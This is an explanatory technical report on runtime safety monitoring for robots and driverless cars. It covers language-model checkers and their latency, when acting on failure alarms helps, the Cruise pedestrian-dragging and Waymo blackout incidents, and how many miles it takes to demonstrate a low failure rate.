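On a real drone, object detection and the MPNet embedding together took 53 ms and planning took 23 ms, so the whole loop could run about ten times a second. The drone had to land on a red box. When another drone occupied the red box, the language model sent the landing drone to a blue box, or to a holding zone if both boxes were occupied. When a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, the drone slowed down, and the model let it continue and land. The tests covered only these situations, at no more than 1 m/s.

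To set *K*, the researchers ran 500 queries on GPT-3.5 and chose 4.3 s, the time within which 95% of the answers arrived. Every answer during the flights arrived in time, but in longer use about one in twenty would be late, and the proof does not cover those cases. The drone could then commit to a default fallback, though that might be a landing site that is occupied. Sinha and colleagues leave this for future work. *K* also limits the choice of model. The drone planned 10 s ahead, so it could not have waited 18.9 s for GPT-4's more accurate answer. The 1.5 s used in the simulation came from an earlier study of GPT-4 and looks optimistic by comparison.

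*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that robots can routinely miss deadlines and still succeed at their tasks, so a high success rate can hide such overruns.

### Language models as checkers in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have this delay. The table gives typical response times and how far a car at 20 m/s travels in that time. The second and third rows come from *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), in which language models direct a humanoid robot, so those times are for whole commands rather than safety checks.

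| Model | Hardware | Typical response time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one-word answer | Desktop graphics card | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| 8 billion parameters, commands | Desktop graphics card | 1.3 s | 25 m |
| Three commercial models, commands | Cloud | 3.7 to 5.9 s | 74 to 118 m |
| 27 billion parameters, step by step | Data-centre processor | 46.9 s | 938 m |

The fastest entry is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut its response time from about 25 s to 0.5 s, chiefly with more efficient software, and limited its answers to "Normal" or "Anomaly". Compressing the model can make it miss most anomalies; with one 4-bit format, it found only 10.6% of those in video.

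The slowest entry, *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), comes from an overlapping group of authors. Its method has a model predict what a car should do in a scene and then compares this with what the car did. On 235 generated video clips, it found 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the correct ones. The paper analyses the errors of one variant, which recognised 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard. At 46.9 s per clip, the method is too slow to intervene during a drive but can review it afterwards.

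A model that answers in half a second can check the road continuously, without a fast detector to trigger it. Runwal and colleagues propose this, arguing that the anomalies it looks for develop over seconds. That may hold for a flooded road ahead, but not for a crate that falls off a truck. With one check a second and half a second to answer, a hazard can go unreported for up to 1.5 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 30 m. The car would then need 55 m of clear road to stop instead of 25 m, and it would have to keep that distance all the time because nothing warns it earlier. A fast alarm lets it drive normally and start slowing down only when something looks unusual. The alarm is now less important for saving computing time, but a fast vehicle still needs it to avoid having to keep the extra 30 m clear at all times.

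Fast detectors have improved too. *ReAP* (2026) describes a failure detector for robot arms that takes 9.7 ms and was more accurate than RoboMeter, another vision-based monitor, in two simulated settings. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a novelty detector that takes about 0.2 ms determines when a simulated robot uses its slow planner. At a middle threshold, the robot did about as well as one that used the slow planner at every step.

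The slow reasoning can also happen in advance. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model looks for possible fallback sites, such as empty flat roofs, during normal flight and stores their positions. A language model also lists general dangers in advance, such as being near people or high temperatures. After an alarm, the robot plans a route to a stored site and uses fast embeddings to avoid places that resemble those dangers.

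On data from a walking robot, the best embedding model judged whether places were safe with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe places) of 90%, compared with 87% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Two other embedding models reached only 73% and 66%. The best embedding model on the robot data was the worst on simulated boat scenes, so a designer would have to test the models for each machine.

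### Misses, wrong answers and missing fallbacks

In a two-stage check, the robot intervenes only if both stages flag a danger. If the fast detector finds a share *d* of the dangers and the language model confirms a share *r* of those, the robot responds to *d* × *r* of them. False-alarm rates multiply in the same way. As a rough example from different tests, MPNet finds 69% of anomalies and GPT-3.5 acts on 82% of the dangerous ones, so together they would respond to about 57% of dangers. Their false-alarm rates, 5% and 28%, would combine to 1.4%. The second stage thus removes most needless interventions, but it also rejects some real dangers and cannot recover those the first stage missed.

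A novelty detector also misses dangers made up of familiar things. A person walking a bicycle across a road, as in Tempe, would probably resemble many normal scenes. If the two checks run side by side, the second doesn't depend on the first alarm. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a fast detector watches for erratic movements and catches 99% of them in one task, while a vision-language model separately checks whether the robot is making progress. The slow check usually has time to catch a lack of progress, but not a sudden danger that the fast detector misses.

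The proof for AESOP shows only that the robot stays within the limits its planner knows, such as walls and the ground, while it waits for the language model. Those limits may not include the anomaly, so a drone that slows down for a flock of birds could still hit the birds before the model answers, unless another part of the system treats them as an obstacle. The anomaly can also make a fallback unsafe, for example when the field chosen for landing is on fire.

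The proof also guarantees only one reachable fallback, and with only one, the language model can only choose between using it and carrying on. The guarantee does not apply if no fallback is reachable at the start, for example when a car's only fallback is braking and a crate is already within its braking distance when the car first detects it.

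## When a robot's alarm is worth acting on

An alarm is useful only if responding to it turns out better than carrying on. Researchers usually test failure monitors by how well they separate failed runs from successful ones, which doesn't show whether the response helps. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested alarm and response together for vision-language-action models, a class that includes OpenVLA. They restarted simulated robots from saved moments and compared runs where the robot intervened with runs where it carried on.

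### Runs rescued and runs ruined

The value of an intervention is the improvement it brings over never intervening. If only success counts, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, calculate it as

$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

Interventions raise the overall success rate only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *p* is the share of runs that would fail without interventions, *r* is the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and *d* is the share of would-be successes that interventions turn into failures.

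Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. Its monitor raises an alarm in 90 of the failures and in 45 of the 900 successes, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the monitor's scores for failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a failed run scores higher than a successful one about 98% of the time. After an alarm, the robot lets go of the object and tries again. Among the runs it interrupts, this rescues 20% of those that would have failed but ruins half of those that would have succeeded. The robot gains 18 successes and loses 22 or 23, so it does slightly worse even though the monitor is excellent. Retrying rescues 18% of all failing runs (*r* = 0.18) and ruins 2.5% of all successful ones (*d* = 0.025). At those rates, the same monitor would help a robot that fails in more than 12% of runs.

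Vasudev and colleagues found much larger losses in language-model agents that answer questions. Their monitor ranked failed runs as riskier than successful ones 94% of the time. Yet even in the best case, acting on its warnings cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38.5% and left another's unchanged. The interventions helped a little in a simulated household, where an agent failed about 89% of its tasks. They rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, so at those rates intervening helps only when the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of its tasks. The 56% is a rough estimate because a 50-task pilot contains only about five successes.

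### Restarting from the same moment

RESCUE obtains these comparisons for robot arms in five steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and the simulator saves the complete state of the robot, scene and controller every 8 or 10 control steps.
2. The researchers restore a saved state and let the learned controller carry on. They add slight noise to the arm's commands so that repeated runs differ, and run each state 4 times, or 16 if the result is close.
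3. From the same state, they run a recovery script instead. The arm freezes, puts down anything it is holding and backs away, and then the learned controller resumes.
4. They compare how often each response succeeds in the time left and how long it takes. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate is at least 50%.
5. They find the state at which a monitor would have raised its alarm and look up what each response achieves from there.

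The researchers calculated the overhead of a third response, stopping and starting over, without simulating it. They ran 128,340 restarts and 1,562 ordinary attempts, 262 of which failed. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the original movement exactly.

The table gives the number of failed runs with at least one recoverable state. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, and π0.5 is a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

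| Controller and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by carrying on | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise in its commands | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise in its commands | 87 | 51 | 41 |

Whether a robot can still recover therefore depends on what it does next. In altered scenes, OpenVLA-OFT tends to get stuck, and backing away lets it start again. When noise causes the failures, carrying on probably works better because the next attempt may succeed, while backing away uses 20 to 30 of the 220 steps allowed. In 32 of the 66 failures in the first row, neither response could rescue the run from any saved state.

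### The cost of a needless reset

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues account for time by measuring the expected cost of completing a task. Resetting the robot counts as one unit, and the time for a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a unit. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm adds a reset and another attempt.

Stopping is worthwhile if the share of successful runs with a false alarm is below

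$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q\,s}{m}$$

where *q* is the share of failures the monitor catches, *s* is the time cost saved per correct alarm and *m* is the net cost of a false alarm. One of the monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for too long. With OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, 13.7% of runs fail, and this monitor catches 87.9% of them, at step 133 on average. All failed runs would otherwise last 220 steps, so each correct alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs 1.24 resets, as much as 14 correct alarms save. The break-even rate is therefore only 1.0%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

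Even if a detector caught every failure at the first step, acting on its alarms would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.8 to 3.3% of successful runs. For π0.5, the limit is 2.0 to 2.4%.

The next table shows how many resets each monitor added per completed task in altered scenes, compared with never intervening. For OpenVLA-OFT, that baseline is 0.30 resets per completed task.

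| Reason for stopping | Controller | False alarms | Added cost, in resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand has hardly moved | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | 0.084 |
| Classifier reads the controller's internal signals | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% | 0.499 |
| Repeated samples of the next action disagree | π0.5 | 2.3% | 0.024 |
| Step 168 reached | OpenVLA-OFT | – | 0.004 |

The π0.5 monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, low enough that its alarms would be worth acting on if it caught every failure immediately. But it misses some failures and catches others late, so acting on its alarms was still estimated to do more harm than good. The least harmful rule in the table uses no sensors and interrupts any run still going at step 168. Most successful runs have finished by then, so it rarely interrupts one, and any harm it adds is too small to distinguish from zero.

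When the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the added loss was 3 to 13 times smaller, but in altered scenes no monitor reliably did better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise loss directly, the chosen threshold produced no alarms in the test in five of eight cases. Stopping reduced the loss in three of six tests on controllers the researchers had deliberately weakened. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a test where 34% of runs failed.

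### A 5% setting that produced 26.5%

The researchers set the classifier's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new data the rate was 26.5%, averaged over three training runs. The main reason is probably that the new data came from tasks that were new to the classifier. The hand-movement monitor's false-alarm rate, which they tested on new runs of familiar tasks, rose only from 5% to about 7%.

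Statistical calibration does not prevent such a shift. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its 5% guarantee to successful runs under the calibration conditions. Even for those runs, the guarantee holds only on average over many calibration sets, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out.

An alarm threshold based on one small set of runs can be misleading. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold at the highest score among 19 successful runs. On average, another successful run under the same conditions has a 5% chance of exceeding it, but about one in twenty sets of 19 runs would have scores so low that the true false-alarm rate was above 15%. Each task has only 20 further successful runs for testing. Showing with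 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful runs without a false alarm.

### Long runs and high scores

A monitor can also seem better at detecting failures than it is, because failed runs last longer. If a test uses the monitor's highest score over the whole run, a longer run has more chances to reach a high value. In RESCUE, every failure ran to the 220-step limit and successful runs ended sooner, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

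The hand-movement monitor ranked 97.9% of pairs correctly when the researchers compared whole runs. When they compared only an early part of each run, with its length fixed for each task, the monitor ranked 63.7% correctly, where chance is 50%. Most of its apparent accuracy came from detecting that a run had already lasted a long time, which is of little use for rescuing the run.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) finds a similar problem in coding agents. It recommends comparing every predictor with one that uses only the run's length, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

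### Alarms that come too early or too late

An early alarm can save more time, but it is based on less evidence. The hand-movement monitor's false alarms came at step 62 on average, in runs that would have succeeded at step 116. Waiting would have let many of these runs succeed, but it would also have reduced the time saved by each correct alarm.

The delay matters even more for a rescue. With OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, the median last recoverable state came at step 44 if the robot carried on and at step 64 if the script took over, counting only failures that had such a state. Every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last state from which carrying on could still succeed. However, an alarm at a random moment would also come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so the late alarms partly reflect how early these runs go wrong. A later alarm isn't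 always worse, because in 8 of 20 failures examined more closely, the script's chance of success fell and then rose again.

A fast repair can make alarms worthwhile. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated household robot that plans 50 movements at a time, enough for 5 s. Their monitor predicts what the cameras should show if the movements work and raises an alarm when the actual images differ too much from that prediction. The controller then replaces the rest of the plan, which takes about 0.3 s. In tests where the researchers disturbed the robot or its objects, this rescued 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. Waiting for the current plan to finish rescued 7.4% and ruined 4.8%.

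By the formula above, the fast repair is worth using if more than about 14% of the runs it interrupts would otherwise fail. It does much less damage than a reset because it keeps the progress the robot has already made. In separate tests without deliberate disturbances, the system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%.

### Laboratory rules as monitors

A monitor that enforces a written rule only checks whether the next action would break the rule, so it doesn't need to predict whether the whole task will fail. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) builds such monitors for simulated laboratory robots. A language model translates each safety rule in advance into a fixed format that lists the substances, the relevant actions, the condition to check and the response. No language model runs while the robot is working. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite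 (the active ingredient of bleach), the monitor activates when the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix, and blocks the action if the two substances would meet.

In 14 simulated tasks, the system blocked or changed the robot's command in 0.07% to 0.42% of control steps. At the highest rate, it would intervene about twice in a run of 500 steps, which is about the length of a run in one of LabGuard's tests. These rates can't be compared directly with RESCUE's false-alarm rates, which are measured per run instead of per step.

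The interventions did not lower the average success rate in any task. With the system, the rate rose from 94.3% to 95.0% for picking up an object and from 33.3% to 46.7% for heating a liquid. The larger gain is slightly bigger than the variation between repeated trials. Blocking one command can disrupt a task much less than a reset, so more false alarms are acceptable from a rule monitor.

A low intervention rate doesn't show that the system catches most dangers. In 100 scripted scenarios, it caught 41 of 70 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 7 of 30 safe ones. Of the 29 it missed, 16 involved hazards it has no type of check for, such as a reaction that produces heat, and the other 13 resulted from errors in translating the rules.

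Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of runs with monitors built by an untrained translator and 23.8% with monitors built by the finished one. Both sets of runs used monitors, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of adding monitors to an unprotected robot. In the 14 tasks, the system itself counted the violations, so the count omits any hazard the system could not recognise.

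A separate pouring test gives a better comparison, because the researchers applied the same checks afterwards to runs with and without the system. With the system, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. The system intervened in 3.2% of steps, as it had more to correct with a weak controller and a deliberately dangerous task. Most of the improvement came from a filter that limits the arm's position and speed and needs no written laboratory rules.

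### From simulation to physical robots

RESCUE's method depends on restoring exactly the same moment, which is impossible once a real cup has broken. But the break-even formula for resets needs only ordinary records. Engineers can run a monitor silently on a physical robot and log when it would have raised an alarm. To measure how well a recovery manoeuvre works, they could respond to a random half of the alarms, provided that ignoring the others is safe.

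The finding that stopping is rarely worthwhile is less likely to carry over, because RESCUE accounts for time and resets but not damage. Suppose each failure also causes damage equivalent to *h* resets, and a correct alarm always comes in time to prevent it. With the hand-movement monitor's figures, stopping then does as well as continuing at *h* = 0.6. If a failure breaks glassware worth one reset (*h* = 1), the acceptable false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 11%, and a monitor with a rate of 7.25% is worth using. When failures can injure people, a much higher rate may be acceptable.

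Existing tests on physical robots don't show whether acting on alarms is worthwhile. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on six physical tasks in *VLA-FAIL*, with about 80 runs for each controller. Their method added only 1 to 3 ms to each decision. They measured whether and when it detected failures, but did not let the robot respond. *Foresight* (2026) set its nominal false-alarm rate at 2% on two simulated benchmarks and 10% on a physical robot. Under RESCUE's assumptions, stopping and resetting at the 10% rate would lose time unless failures were much more common or caused damage.

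LabGuard's simulator supplies the contents, volume and temperature of every container, but a physical robot would have to work these out from labels, records and sensors. If the robot mistakes a beaker of bleach for water, a correctly translated rule will still let it pour in acid.

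## Driverless taxis that pulled over or waited, 2023 and 2025

A robot arm that stops needlessly on a laboratory bench mostly loses time, but a driverless taxi that stops in a city street can block an ambulance. If the taxi moves out of the way, it can injure someone it has failed to detect. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. In December 2025, a power cut in the same city left cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, standing at dark traffic signals while they waited for remote staff to respond.

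### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, its fallback should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state in which a crash is less likely. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 4, the vehicle must reach this state by itself, while at level 3 it may rely on a person to take over.

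How a driverless car responds to a fault depends on what still works. In January 2024 Cruise filed the results of an investigation it had commissioned, including a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). The review lists five degraded states that Cruise had defined for its cars. In the first and mildest, the car finishes its shift. In the second, it completes its trip and returns for repair. In the third, it pulls over at the side of the road. In the fourth, it slows gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. In the fifth, the main driving software has failed completely, and the car stops quickly in its own lane.

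The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that every such stop has to meet. Without one, a company can claim that a car standing in the middle of an intersection has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith would arguably class a system as level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not pause there.

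### How the Cruise car came to drag a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing 5th Street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The table follows Exponent's reconstruction, with times measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
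| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | It detects a wheel fault and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian only if it had requested braking at least 0.78 s before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. The car reacted about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 s before the braking deadline, which suggests that the car could have avoided her by responding to that collision, though Exponent concludes that it might not have avoided her even then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi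 Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a 2024 analysis, also argues that the car had several ways to avoid the first impact. The car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, but its planner did not account for the possibility that one might hit the other.

The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a fallback based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. An emergency stop would have kept the car where it was. For less severe collisions, the car made an "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic.

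Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that feed the collision detector picked up only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. Flickering labels, which had contributed to the Tempe crash, did not affect this response, because the software treated any small unidentified object as a pedestrian after a collision.

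The second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even after misjudging the collision.

The car stood still for only 0.05 s between the two movements. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. It stopped again only because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and a monitor for mechanical faults treated this as a malfunction. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

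Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that Exponent often works for defendants and that the public version of its review is heavily redacted. Exponent also relied on data that Cruise supplied. Exponent's account of why the car moved is still plausible, since it attributes the dragging to Cruise's own software and map.

### What Cruise changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software and describes an update to the collision detector. Cruise states that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the update.

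Cruise does not explain in the filing how the new software determines whether to pull over after a collision. Staying put after every collision would be one way to prevent a repeat, but a car with a scratched door might then block a lane unnecessarily. Cruise also doesn't report how often the updated car would stop in traffic when it could safely pull over, so the drawbacks of the change are unclear.

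Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time, its cars had driven just over five million miles, so the estimate depended on simulations and a review of past driving. Cruise later accepted the investigation's findings and replaced several of its leaders, but it never recovered from losing its permit and eventually shut down.

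### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The rule at a dark traffic signal is to treat the junction as a four-way stop, and Waymo's cars were programmed to follow it. But a car could also request confirmation from a remote employee before it crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some cars and added to the congestion.

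At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo manager explained that the cars coped well at first, but as the outage lasted into the evening they met more dark signals and sent more requests, so answers took longer and cars stood at intersections. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the affected area and stopped 1,593 times. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. That is one such stop for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some cars may have stopped elsewhere.

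The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo had told the state regulator in January that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

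The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City staff called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, a city supervisor contrasted this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The mayor ended up texting Waymo's co-chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes his 5:46 pm message about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm, and at 8:24 pm the executive told him all the places he had reported were clear.

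### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo has not published how often its cars normally request help or how long a response takes, so the numbers in this example are invented, except for the fleet size, which is close to the real one. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On an ordinary day each car requests help once every 80 minutes, so the assistants receive ten requests a minute, half of what they can handle. If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in 200 has to wait for a free assistant.

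Now every traffic signal goes dark. Each car reaches a dark signal after an average of ten minutes of driving and requests confirmation from staff every time. At first the fleet sends 80 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 20.

| Time since the signals went dark | Cars standing still | Time until a car that asks now can go |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10 | 1 min |
| 5 min | 240 | 12 min |
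| 10 min | 380 | 19 min |
| 30 min | 570 | 29 min |
| Long outage | 600 | 30 min |

The queue stops growing only because cars that are standing still don't meet new signals. Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of assistants, *S* the minutes per request and *Z* the minutes a car drives between requests. Once every assistant is busy, the staff answer *c*/*S* requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every *NS*/*c* minutes. It drives for *Z* of those minutes and stands still for the rest:

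$$W=\frac{NS}{c}-Z$$

With these numbers, *W* is 40 − 10 = 30 minutes. The same staff could keep up with about 220 cars in the same outage. A single car would get its answer in a minute, so a test of one car at a dark signal would not reveal the problem.

The next table compares some changes to the system in a long outage.

| Change | Cars standing still | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 min |
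| Twice as many assistants | 400 | 10 min |
| Half the cars withdrawn beforehand | 200 | 10 min |
| Twice as many cars, same staff | 1,400 | 70 min |
| Cars ask at only one dark signal in five | 16 | Just over 1 min |

Having the cars ask for help less often works far better here than doubling the staff. Extra staff would also have little to do on ordinary days, when even 20 assistants are busy only half the time. Waymo said at the hearing that it had about 70 remote staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but it's unclear how many were on duty or how many other cities they were serving.

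A real outage can be worse than the modelled one because stalled cars can block each other, as Smith observed with Waymo cars. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that cannot move until they release the one in front. Smith suspects, from experience of the wider industry, that poor sorting and assignment of requests can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. Failed mobile networks could also have cut the cars off from their assistants, though Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

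The power cut acted much like a shared failure. Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but all the requests had the same cause, so it was a mistake to plan staff numbers as if requests would be independent. Because the cause is shared, staff can also answer hundreds of cars at once with one message that the power is out in a district.

### What Waymo changed in 2026

Waymo's main change is an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. Smart Cities Dive reported that the rollout of the update was under way by 5 January 2026.

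At the March hearing Waymo also said that it had adjusted its driving software, given its emergency line staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there are per remote operator or when it would have more capacity. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how the fleet would cope with another surge. The fleet has also grown from about 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time of the outage to more than 4,000, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

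Regulators have started to respond. The DMV is drafting rules on the responsiveness of remote drivers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same report, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for mandatory backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (July 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency services.

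### When a car should ask

The case for asking a person is strong after a collision. The car is already stopped, so waiting does little harm unless the car is blocking something urgent or another vehicle might hit it. Serious collisions are rare, so staff will seldom get several such requests at once. A person may also notice something the software has missed. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging entirely.

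There is some evidence that Cruise's remote staff could have given the right answer. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the car and could "see and hear the bumps". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) also finds that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The car moved without waiting for them. The investigators could not interview these employees, so the notes are weaker evidence than the car's data.

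There is a case for letting the car decide at a dark traffic signal, because the junction has a clear rule, many cars may need an answer at the same time, and a car that waits in the intersection causes harm. This holds only if the car crosses safely without help, since a mistake can kill someone. Waymo's account omits how often remote staff corrected a car at a dark signal, so neither the safety benefit of the old checks nor the risk of dropping some of them is known. The company's favourable crash statistics cover its driving as a whole, so they cannot be used to determine either one.

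Both companies responded by changing what the car decides for itself. Cruise concluded that its software had chosen the wrong fallback, so the company corrected that choice. Its recall filing doesn't mention having the car ask a person first. Waymo concluded that its cars asked a person too often, given the size of its fleet.

A car that still requests confirmation also needs a rule for when no answer comes. After a collision, it can stay where it is. At a dark signal, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop after a set time. In the invented example, a two-minute limit would cut the number of cars standing still from 600 to about 130. But about 70% of requests would expire unanswered, so most cars would stand in the road for two minutes and then cross without confirmation. If the software is good enough to cross unaided after two minutes, it would do better to check the queue length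 first and request confirmation only when an answer is likely to come quickly.

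## Measuring how often a learned controller fails

To decide how much delay a safety check is worth, designers need to know how often the learned controller fails and how often the monitor misses the failure. Both rates are hard to measure when failures are rare. Cruise, for example, had to rely partly on simulations to estimate how often a collision like the one in San Francisco would recur, because its cars had driven too few miles for a direct estimate. Driverless cars still provide some of the best data, because US companies must report crashes and at least one also publishes its mileage.

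### Three divided by the miles driven

Suppose a car fails with probability *p* in each mile, independently of other miles. Its probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

A high failure rate makes a long failure-free drive unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the drive would have had only a 5% chance of succeeding:

$$e^{-pn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

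If a car drives a million miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails at most three times per million miles. The true rate may be much lower, but the test is too short to establish that.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. Fortune (2016) reports 32,028 US deaths in 2013 over about 3 trillion miles, or 1.07 per 100 million miles. The paper used 1.09, and dividing 3 by that rate gives its figure of 275 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

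The 275 million miles have to pass without a single death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A car as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car ten times safer would still have about a one in four chance of at least one death over that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate that their cars are safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

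### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a stricter target. A flight-control failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than once in a billion hours. By the same rule, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take about 342,000 years with one system running continuously, or 342 years with a thousand copies.

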